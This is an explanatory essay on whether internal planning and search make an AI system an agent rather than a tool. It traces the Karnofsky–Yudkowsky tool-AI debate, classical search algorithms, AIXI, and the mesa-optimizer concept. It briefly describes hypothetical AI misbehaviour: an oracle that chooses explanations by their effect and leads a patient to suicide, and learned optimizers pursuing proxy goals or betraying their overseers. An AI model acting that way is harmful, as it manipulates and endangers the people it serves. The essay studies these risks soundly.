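# Internal planning and search as the test of whether an AI system is an agent or a tool

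## The question: does planning inside a system make it an agent?

In writing about AI, an agent is roughly a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, while a tool does a job for a person and leaves the choices to them. A program that trades shares overnight looks like an agent, and a spell-checker like a tool. The difference matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because many of their worries concern systems that pursue their own goals, and a very capable tool might bring much of the benefit with less danger.

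The definitions of agent and tool are unsettled, though. Some writers distinguish the two by the system's outputs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes tool AIs as systems that only classify, predict or infer, while humans approve and carry out every action. Another proposal distinguishes them by how the system works internally. On this view, an agent generates possible actions or outcomes, predicts and compares them, and acts on the best, while a tool applies learned rules or retrieves answers. An argument from 2012 shows how differently the two definitions can classify a system.

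### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on Google Maps

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was a charity working on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level in every relevant domain. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program maximizes nothing in the world, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

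Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed body of data. They differ only in the last step, where the tool summarizes the calculation for the user and the agent executes the action. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which he thought was possible with nearly all modern software.

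He had sketched such a program a year earlier, in a correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a co-founder of Skype. The sketch that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed is a loop: take each possible action, predict its outcome, score the outcome, keep the action if it beats the best so far, and report the winner at the end. In symbols, the program reports

a* = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D)),

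where A is the set of possible actions, D the data, f the function that predicts an outcome, U the score that expresses what the user asked for, and "argmax" means the action with the highest value. To turn this tool into an agent, a programmer need only replace "report" with "execute". Tallinn pressed that point. Anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking the predictor for the best next move and carried it out; his example was a program that asks which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Would that be easy? "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky replied. He agreed that the system would be dangerous but worried more about the person using it.

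Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the 2012 post in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called the proposed system a "planning Oracle" and argued that it would need most of an agent's machinery: "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides." He found four unexplained components in the sketch: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way of finding good plans without trying every possible action, and a way of explaining the result. He also doubted that software naturally takes the form of a tool, because a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission and a car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver.

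The sharpest dispute was over the explaining step. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Suppose the designers therefore require plans that people can understand, and the program starts choosing its explanations by their effect on the listener. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the program replies that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. This is a fair warning about a program that scores its own reports, but Karnofsky specified in the comments that he meant a fixed routine for displaying results, with no score behind it. Yudkowsky replied that such a routine might be possible for a superhuman planner but would at the least be hard to build.

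Yudkowsky had earlier made the broader claim that even an AI that only answers questions has to work as a powerful optimization process, because it must pick good answers out of an enormous space of possible ones. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread on this part of the post, reprints the passage. Karnofsky found the claim vague and thought Yudkowsky hadn't explained why such a process could not run in tool mode, as ordinary software does.

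The exchange suggests a criterion that neither man quite adopted: a system is an agent if it internally searches over actions or outcomes. Taken literally, this makes Google Maps an agent. Karnofsky would have rejected that, and Yudkowsky claimed only that a planning tool and an agent share most of their parts and many of their hazards. The two men disagree about whether the risk comes from the calculation or the execution.

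Other accounts of agency give planning a smaller place, and on Chai and Railton's (2026) account a system can be an agent without planning at all. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, they list seven capacities that a system can have in varying degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of its options, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, and they see little reason to deny that it is a very modest agent.

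### Three robots on a small grid

A hypothetical delivery robot can illustrate the criterion. It works in a district with two streets running east to west, South Street and North Street. Three cross streets connect them, named First, Second and Third from west to east. The depot is at South and First, and the customer is at North and Third. Each block takes one minute to drive, except on North Street, where traffic makes it two. Four routes lead from the depot to the customer without passing any corner twice.

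| Route from the depot | Minutes | After the closure described below |
|---|---|---|
| East, east, north | 3 | blocked |
| East, north, east | 4 | 4 |
| North, east, east | 5 | 5 |
| North, east, south, east, north | 6 | blocked |

Engineers could build the robot in several ways. A table robot carries a list of addresses with directions beside each one, and the entry for this customer is "east, east, north". A rule robot has a habit instead of a list. It learned from many practice deliveries to drive east until it is level with the customer, then turn north. A search robot uses a map with driving times to generate the four routes, adds up the minutes for each and takes the quickest. All three drive along South Street and up Third, so nobody watching from the pavement could tell them apart.

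Then a crew digs up South Street between Second and Third. The table robot reaches Second Street, where its next instruction is "east", and stops at the barrier. The rule robot stops there too, because it is not yet level with the customer and its rule still gives "east". If someone has marked the closure on the search robot's map, it has two routes left and takes the four-minute one up Second Street. With an out-of-date map, it would drive to the barrier like the others, but if it can then remove the closed block from its map, it searches again from there and still arrives in four minutes.

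The table robot and the rule robot fail for the same reason. Each stores only the result of someone's planning, or of practice, that favoured one route while South Street was open. The search robot compares the routes afresh, so its answer can change when the facts do. Chai and Railton point out that wired-in responses, in living things and machines alike, require little thought and work well in circumstances that recur, but adapt poorly when circumstances change. The rule is less rigid than the table, however. If a new customer moves in at North and Second, the table has no entry, while the rule yields "east, north", which happens to be the quickest way.

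Most of the vocabulary for the subject comes out of this example. *Search* means generating alternatives and comparing them by some score before settling on one. *Planning* is search in which the alternatives are actions or sequences of actions and the score depends on their predicted results. The score is the *objective*, in this case total driving time, the less the better. The map with its driving times is the *world model*, the part of the system that predicts what would follow from an action. (Writers on AI risk often call a system that searches in this way an optimizer, a word with an exact definition of its own.)

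A *heuristic* is a rule, built in or learned, that gives a good answer or a good guess without comparing the alternatives. The rule robot's habit is a heuristic. Search programs also use heuristics, because the number of alternatives grows fast. On a grid with ten streets in each direction, 48,620 routes lead from the south-west corner to the north-east corner even if the robot drives only north or east. A practical planner therefore estimates how far each corner is from the goal and extends the promising routes first. Yudkowsky said he would first try A*, a standard algorithm of this kind, if he had to design Google Maps. Real route planners are also search programs.

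A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, however the system computes it. Before the roadworks, all the robots had the same policy for this delivery but computed it differently. Behaviour is therefore an uncertain guide to how a system works inside, and even the roadworks are not a decisive test. The district has seven blocks, each open or closed, so its streets have 128 possible states. An engineer could work out the best route for each state in advance and store 128 answers per customer. This larger table would match the search robot everywhere in the district. On the ten-by-ten grid, which has 180 blocks, such a table would need about 1.5 × 10^54 entries, more than any machine could hold.

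As an alternative to search, a better rule is a more realistic explanation than a bigger table. The rule "If the way east is closed, go north one block and carry on east" gets past these roadworks without comparing anything, but it doesn't cover the case where the crew digs up Third Street instead. Varied tests can therefore make search more or less likely as an explanation, but one success on one new problem is weak evidence.

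Systems also differ in how they learned. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. *Model-free* reinforcement learning, which the rule robot used, does this without an explicit world model that the designers built in for planning. *Model-based* reinforcement learning has such a model, as in a robot that measures the driving times for itself and then plans on the resulting map. These labels describe only what the designers built in. With enough practice on enough closures, a model-free system might conceivably develop something like a map, and a comparison of routes, that nobody designed.

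### Looking inside a trained network

An engineer can find out whether the search robot plans by reading its code, but this does not work for a trained neural network. A network is a long series of arithmetical operations arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs score well, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. One run from input to output, through a fixed number of layers in sequence, is a *forward pass*. Researchers examine the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes during the pass. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. If a network drove the delivery robot, a probe might reveal, while the robot was still at the depot, whether it was going to turn up Second Street or Third. That would show that the information is present, but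 the network might not use it. To find out, researchers carry out an *intervention*, in which they change, replace or delete activations and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, they might copy in activations from a run in which South Street was closed, a technique called activation patching. If the robot then turned up Second Street although South Street was clear, those activations would evidently help to steer it. Even so, the experiment would not show that the network had compared two routes, since a rule that responds to closures could produce the same result.

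Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were already arguing about opacity in 2012. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed an experiment in which people would compute the policy of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, print it in readable form, and examine it before implementing anything. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI draws its predictions from a gigantic range of programs, and that nobody could say what the representations inside them refer to. He thought most AI algorithms were hard to understand to some degree, and cited the 107 algorithms blended by the winner of the Netflix Prize, a competition in recommending films. Karnofsky answered that developers regularly build interfaces that make difficult calculations easy to understand, such as the route display in Google Maps.

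In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that he had once considered the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate to explain why so few experts worried about AI risk, but had since changed his view. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and both deep learning (training many-layered networks) and reinforcement learning seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools. His change of mind is weaker evidence about the distinction than it may seem, because the biggest factor was social. He had expected experts to have strong counterarguments to the institute's worries and found that they mostly had none.

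The point about transparency does bear directly on his original proposal, which relied on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution. In a trained network, no programmer wrote the calculation. An engineer can still prevent the network's output from being carried out automatically, but may have no idea whether that output came from comparing plans or from applying a learned rule. Is search what matters for safety, or would a system that reached the same decisions by rule be just as dangerous? And can anyone tell whether a given network is searching?

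## Heuristic search in classical AI and what AI risk arguments took from it

The idea that intelligent systems work by searching is much older than the dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research in the 1950s, turned it into a general hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975). They proposed that a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure", and called this the heuristic search hypothesis. A symbol structure is any expression that a computer can store and alter, such as an equation, a board position or a half-finished proof. They based the hypothesis on twenty years of experience with programs and had no proof of it.

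Newell and Simon held that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates. They also used this idea to explain how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is, a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. A chess player, for example, can recognize checkmate without knowing how to bring it about. Since nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, a chess program generates ordinary moves and evaluates them with approximate measures.

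### Means-ends analysis and A*

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had already built a general program of this kind, the General Problem Solver, in about 1957. According to the University of Texas at Austin's summary, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, it used a set of states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding the differences between two states, and a table showing which operators might reduce which differences. The program used a method called *means-ends analysis*, in which it compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked up an operator to reduce it.

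Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a simple equation like 5x + 3 = 2x + 12. The goal is an expression of the form "x = a number". The 2x on the right doesn't belong there, so the program subtracts it from both sides and gets 3x + 3 = 12. It then subtracts 3 to get 3x = 9, and divides by 3 to get x = 3. Newell and Simon counted this as search, although the procedure never compares two alternatives, because their hypothesis requires only that a system produce candidates until one passes the test. The search robot in the delivery district had a more demanding task, since it compared four routes and took the quickest.

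A program can find the cheapest route without listing every route. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, set out the A* algorithm for doing so. The program keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored from. It always continues from the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. For roads between cities, they suggested the straight-line distance as the estimate, since no road can be shorter.

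Suppose one road leads 30 km to town A, which is 50 km from the goal in a straight line, and another leads 20 km to town B, which is 90 km from the goal. Then f is 80 for A and 110 for B, so the program explores from A first, although B is closer to the start. If the only road onward from A leads away from the goal to a town with an f of 115, the program explores from B next.

Hart and his colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never exceeds the true remaining distance. When the program picks the goal from its list, no distance is left to estimate, so f is the length of the route it has found. If a shorter route existed, some place along it would still be on the list with a lower f, and the program would have picked that place first. An estimate of zero everywhere also meets the condition, but better estimates generally reduce the search because the program spends less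 effort on places in the wrong direction.

### The arithmetic of explosion

Newell and Simon described the difficulty with a formula. If every state leads to B new ones, a search tree of depth D has B^D end states. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so four half-moves (two by each player) lead to 35^4, or about 1.5 million, end positions.

Chess programs have reduced this work since about 1958 with *alpha-beta pruning*, which doesn't change the result. Suppose a program has found that one move leaves it a pawn ahead against the best replies. It tries a second move, and the first reply it checks wins a knight for the opponent. The second move is worse than the first whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can drop it. The saving is greatest when the program examines the best moves first. It then needs to examine only two groups of end positions. In one group,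 the program has played its best moves against every possible reply. In the other, the opponent has played the best replies to every possible move. Over four half-moves, each group contains 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. One position belongs to both groups, so the total is 2,449.

| Half-moves | End positions in the full tree | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
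| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

At a million positions a second, searching the full tree to a depth of eight half-moves takes 26 days, while searching the pruned tree takes three seconds. The pruned tree still grows exponentially with depth. Perfect pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Newell and Simon concluded that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing exponentially, and that the amount of search doesn't measure the intelligence involved. Chess programs of the time grew trees of as many as a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Research on chess masters suggested that they recognize perhaps 50,000 patterns on the board, which bring moves to mind. A good representation can remove the need for search altogether. One example is the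 puzzle of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

Defining an agent by its internal search is awkward because a system that learns more about its field may search less and perform better. The definition would then count the expert as less of an agent than the beginner.

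### Knowledge, robots and computing power

Some researchers considered knowledge even more important. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that store specialists' knowledge, typically as rules), argued in the 1970s that a program's power comes mostly from its knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. His work with Joshua Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, supported this view. In 1975, Newell and Simon named DENDRAL among the few programs that performed at an expert level. But DENDRAL also generated candidate molecules and tested them against the data. It used chemists' knowledge to keep the list of candidates short, which Newell and Simon saw as the purpose of knowledge.

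Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a more basic objection. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he described mobile robots built in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, with no central model of the world and no planner. Brooks held that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, looking again instead of predicting. "Intelligence without Reason", from the same year, argued that AI's conventions about thought, including its focus on planning and problem solving, miss large parts of intelligence. Oren Etzioni's "Intelligence without Robots" objected that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without building robots, and proposed operating systems and databases as cheaper environments.

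A robot like Brooks's might get around the barrier on South Street without a map. But it could not have avoided the barrier by choosing another street before leaving the depot, because nothing in it represents streets it can't see. His robots are therefore good evidence that a machine can act on its own without planning, but much weaker evidence that it can do without planning in tasks that depend on distant consequences.

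Newell and Simon knew of no theory that ruled out good chess by brute force, but they thought experience with large search trees made it unpromising. In 1997, however, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by massive, deep search. Drawing on such cases, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but loses in the long run to methods that can use ever more computation. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale this way without limit. In the board game Go, twenty years after chess, the winning programs combined them, using self-play to learn how good a position is.

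A week later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had only moved elsewhere. People design image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the frame, and they choose the training data and methods. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Most of his examples concern learning, however, and do not address the chess result. Sutton's case for search is limited in a different way, because his examples of its success are chess and Go, where a program can calculate exactly which position a move leads to. His other examples, speech and vision, show the success of statistics and learning. These examples give no direct reason to expect search to do as well where the program must also learn what its actions lead to.

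### From the textbook agent to AIXI

In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, only some agents plan. The book defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A *simple reflex agent* applies rules to what it currently perceives, and a more complex version also keeps track of things it cannot currently see. A *goal-based agent* predicts where its actions would lead and chooses ones that reach a goal. A *utility-based agent* gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that it can choose between several ways of reaching the goal and weigh uncertain outcomes by their probability.

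The rule robot is a reflex agent in this scheme. A goal-based robot would take any route that reached the customer, while the search robot looks for the quickest one, which makes it a simple utility-based agent. The textbook calls all three agents, so planning distinguishes one kind of agent from another rather than agents from tools.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the utility-based agent to a mathematical extreme, with reward as the utility. At each step k, the agent takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. If its last step is m, it chooses

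a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The final sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each program represents a possible world, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The rest of the formula resembles a chess tree in that the agent takes its best action at each future step, but AIXI uses a weighted average over everything the world might do next in place of an opponent's reply.

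The formula uses no heuristic, since it covers every sequence of actions under every computable model of the world. No computer can carry it out. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps, but its computing time per action grows as t × 2^l. Even when l is only 100, 2^l is about 10^30. Newell and Simon could imagine a system that searches an exponentially growing tree at a constant rate, but they had explicitly excluded such machines by confining their hypothesis to systems with scarce resources.

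### What the risk arguments kept

Some later writing on AI risk openly draws on this tradition. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the field's standard model, a machine that optimizes a fixed objective people give it, is dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky mentioned A* and raised the problem of combinatorial explosion, though not under that name. The debt is less certain in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where intelligence means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Newell and Simon measured intelligence by a system's "ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations, difficulties and complexities". The two ideas are similar, but philosophers discussed reasoning from ends to means long before computers existed.

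The utility function has a separate origin in economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Steve Omohundro drew on that tradition in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) to argue that self-improving systems would tend to become expected utility maximizers. The picture of advanced AI as a planner with a utility function therefore combines a method from classical AI with a standard of rational choice from economics.

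AI risk arguments kept two ideas from the heuristic search hypothesis: that a system generates and tests candidates, and that the test is separate from the machinery used to find candidates that pass it. Because of this separation, it makes sense to worry about a very capable search with a badly chosen goal. The arguments mostly dropped the symbol structures, since they are meant to hold whatever the machine is made of, and they mostly dropped the stopping rule too. Newell and Simon's problem solver can stop at the first candidate that passes, in keeping with Simon's view that people usually settle for an option that is good enough. A maximizer has to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to all the others.

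The largest change concerns the scarcity of computation. A risk argument can reasonably leave out how a machine avoids the combinatorial explosion, because any machine that plans well in the real world must have avoided it somehow. But the method affects how much the machine actually searches. A machine that relies on something like the grandmaster's 50,000 patterns may search very little, even though a perfect searcher would often choose the same moves.

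## Optimized systems and optimizing systems

Anyone who thinks search is dangerous needs a definition that refers to a system's internals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed the definition from which much of the later debate starts. The paper distinguishes what somebody has optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

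The word "internally" in this definition excludes systems whose designers did the searching. The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans or strategies, so the definition covers more than planning. For example, a program that searches for the shortest proof of a theorem is an optimizer, although none of its options is an action. The objective must be explicit, which excludes systems whose objective exists only in an observer's description. Any object maximizes some function. A brick maximizes one that scores how closely something behaves like that brick, but nothing inside the brick uses the function to choose anything.

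### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the weights for one that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and the score it optimizes the *base objective*. If the trained network runs its own search, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the score it optimizes the *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

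Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. For example, an agent might be trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent has learned to search for red things, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

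In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger explained why he and his co-authors defined optimizers by their mechanism. A model that searches and one that relies on heuristics can behave identically in training, as the delivery robots did before the roadworks, and then differ in new situations. To guess which one training will produce, one has to know what each looks like inside and, for instance, how simple it is. In the paper, Hubinger and his co-authors worry about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

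### When training might produce a search

A network trained on tic-tac-toe doesn't need to learn to search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful when tasks vary, because heuristics have to work in every situation the network will meet, while a search only has to handle the current one.

Their toy model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Let N be the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and let P be the bits of optimization that training supplies. The network adds x bits by searching in each situation, and training uses up f(x) of its P bits to build a network that can do so. The rest goes into tuning the network's heuristics and has to cover all N situations. Training then favours

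x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x].

With the illustrative values P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, training can produce a search of at most 20 bits.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Bits per situation from a 20-bit search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Search wins easily in the last row, but the model's assumptions favor it. Many situations don't need completely different policies. The rule robot's single rule, to go east and then north, worked for a whole district. The model also assumes that a search is about equally hard to build however varied the world is, but a search is only as good as its predictions, and a more varied world presumably takes more learning to predict. The authors call many of their simplifying assumptions questionable.

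A preference for simple solutions may also favour search. Directions through a long maze are long, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short, so a strong enough bias towards short programs could produce a maze-solver even if training used only one maze. Large networks have more room for a search, and networks that can store intermediate results can search for longer. Learning to predict people might also help, since a network that can model how people choose could reuse that machinery to make its own choices.

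Developers can make a learned search less likely by restricting the tasks, or by penalizing running time so that training favours heuristics worked out in advance. They can also build a search in by hand, as the designers of Go and chess programs did, so that the network gains less from learning one. Training may also fail to find a search, because it improves a network by small steps and a fragment of a search algorithm may bring no improvement. These considerations are all theoretical. "Risks from Learned Optimization" deliberately gave no examples, because its authors expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

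### Five test cases

The *bottle cap* became the standard test after Daniel Filan used it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) against definitions based on a system's effects. On such definitions, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap therefore optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, which would otherwise spill or evaporate, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, gave his own liver as a second example. He would earn nothing without it, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. His later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* challenged the same definitions with optimizers that make no difference to the outcome. If a spare delivery robot stands ready to replace the search robot, the parcel arrives either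 way, but the search robot still plans its route.

A bottle cap is clearly not an optimizer under Hubinger's definition, since it has no options and no objective. A thermostat is a harder case because it may well store its target temperature explicitly, which is something like an explicit objective. But it turns the heating on by rule when the room is too cold and never compares heating with not heating, so it does no search.

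Suppose a sorting routine runs through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, but that number appears nowhere in the program. The routine therefore has no explicit objective and is not an optimizer. A program that generated every possible ordering, counted the out-of-order pairs in each and kept the ordering with none would be an optimizer. It would be hopelessly slow, but it would produce the same sorted lists as the first routine.

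Some networks pick their highest-scoring output. An image classifier, for example, calculates one number for "dog" and another for "cat", and answers with the larger. Read literally, the definition seems to cover this, because the classifier selects from possible outputs by a score. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless say that image classifiers in general do not optimize, and *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees about the dog-and-cat case. Perhaps the best defence of excluding classifiers is that the numbers are the network's answer, not an evaluation of possible answers, and taking the larger one adds almost nothing to the work of recognizing the animal. This defence is weaker for a game-playing network that estimates the future reward of each move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Hubinger and colleagues evidently don't think that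 final choice is enough to make the network an optimizer, since they discuss such networks as systems that might go on to learn a search. It is unclear how much comparing would be enough, and they admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

*Gradient descent*, the usual training algorithm, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights to improve it. This calculation compares the present network with its close neighbours, although the algorithm never compares two finished networks. The harder issue is that the objective is an input, like the network itself, and without one gradient descent optimizes nothing. Readers of the paper therefore disagree over whether gradient descent fits its definition of an optimizer, although the authors plainly count learning algorithms as optimizers. Some say the optimizer is the algorithm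 together with one fixed objective, which any actual training run has in its code. Others say a system is an optimizer whenever it is searching by some objective, wherever that objective came from.

Whether an optimizer needs a lasting objective of its own matters for classifying language models. A model might search for a cheap flight when one user asks for it, then drop that goal when the next user wants a sonnet. Under the stricter reading, which requires a lasting objective, this model is not a mesa-optimizer. Under the looser reading, which accepts an objective taken from the user's request, it may be one for the length of a conversation. The wording of the paper's definition suits the looser reading, although its discussion of *the* mesa-objective, which training finds and the model keeps, suits the stricter one. Human beings, the paper's main example of mesa-optimizers, fit the stricter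 reading badly, since it is doubtful that a brain stores any single explicit objective.

### Definitions that ignore the inside

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure that needs no knowledge of mechanism. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counted the outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's preferences, as the one it achieved:

optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

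An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 therefore represents 10 bits. In the delivery district, the quickest of four routes represents 2 bits, whether the robot found it with a table, a rule or a search. On the ten-by-ten grid, the quickest of 48,620 routes represents about 15.6 bits. Sorting ten different items represents nearly 22 bits, because only one of their 3,628,800 orderings is correct.

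The measure captures how small a target the system hit, but not how the system hit it. It also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum thread, gives the example of a problem where solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to fix this by measuring every outcome's value against that of the worst. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can then ruin the result, and the review ends without a satisfactory measure.

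Yudkowsky required that calling something an optimizer predict events better than a simpler description would, so that not everything improbable would count as one. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to does not improve the prediction. Filan objected that this test breaks down for anyone who has a program's source code, since they can calculate what the program will do without mentioning goals. He wanted a definition that an engineer could apply to the code before running it, but in a later review of his post he said he knew of none.

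*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) considers the whole physical system instead of a separate optimizer. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414…, provided that the new value is positive and not too large. (From a negative value it may head for −1.414… instead.) A ball in a valley also meets the definition, as does a growing tree, which puts out new shoots after somebody saws it down. Billiard balls in motion don't meet it, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a capped bottle of water, because the water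 just stays where it was, and a spilled drop doesn't return to the bottle.

Flint places a face-recognition network outside his category. He also discusses the bottle cap, the ball and gradient descent. The other verdicts in the last column below apply his definition to cases he did not discuss.

| Case | Searches by an explicit objective | Moves to a small target despite disturbances |
|---|---|---|
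| Bottle cap | no | no |
| Ball in a valley | no | yes |
| Thermostat and room | no | yes |
| Sorting by swapping neighbours | no | yes |
| Image classifier | no, on the authors' reading | no |
| Gradient descent with a fixed objective | yes | yes |

Flint's category is the larger one in this table, but it doesn't contain every search. A route-finding program stores the best route it has found so far. If somebody replaces that route with a bad one falsely labeled as taking one minute, the program will print the bad route. A search can also run perfectly on a false map and produce a route that is useless on the real streets.

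### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper on learned optimization, Abram Demski argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A *selector* can build an option, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice counts. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. A *controller*, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, so it has to correct its course as it goes, and every correction affects what it can do next.

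The search robot both selects and controls. It selects among four routes on its map, where it can try each one without consequence, and then controls a vehicle on real streets, where a wrong turn wastes minutes. Chess programs combine the two in the same way, since they consider many moves but can play only one. Demski thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a selector inside it. Evolution and the training of a neural network to steer a robot are both selectors that produce controllers.

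Demski doesn't claim to have a precise boundary between selectors and controllers. He regards natural selection as an obvious selector, although it runs continuously and has no final output. This conflicts with a distinction he considers, that a selector is judged only on its final result and a controller on every step. When testing each option uses a lot of resources, a selector must also choose its tests carefully, which makes it behave like a controller.

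He objects that the Hubinger definition covers only selection. He agrees that bottle caps are no cause for worry, but the definition also leaves out thermostats and much more powerful systems of the same general kind. Plants, for example, achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings, and guided missiles may track a target with a simple world model and steer by formula. He suspects that systems become agent-like some way before they begin to search. He thinks a powerful controller without any search might be badly misaligned, though it would not carry out a betrayal it had explicitly planned. *Two senses of "optimizer"* warns of a related confusion, in which arguments shift from discussing a program that solves an optimization problem to discussing a system that acts on the world to bring something about. It suggests reserving "consequentialist" or "goal-directed" for the system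 that acts.

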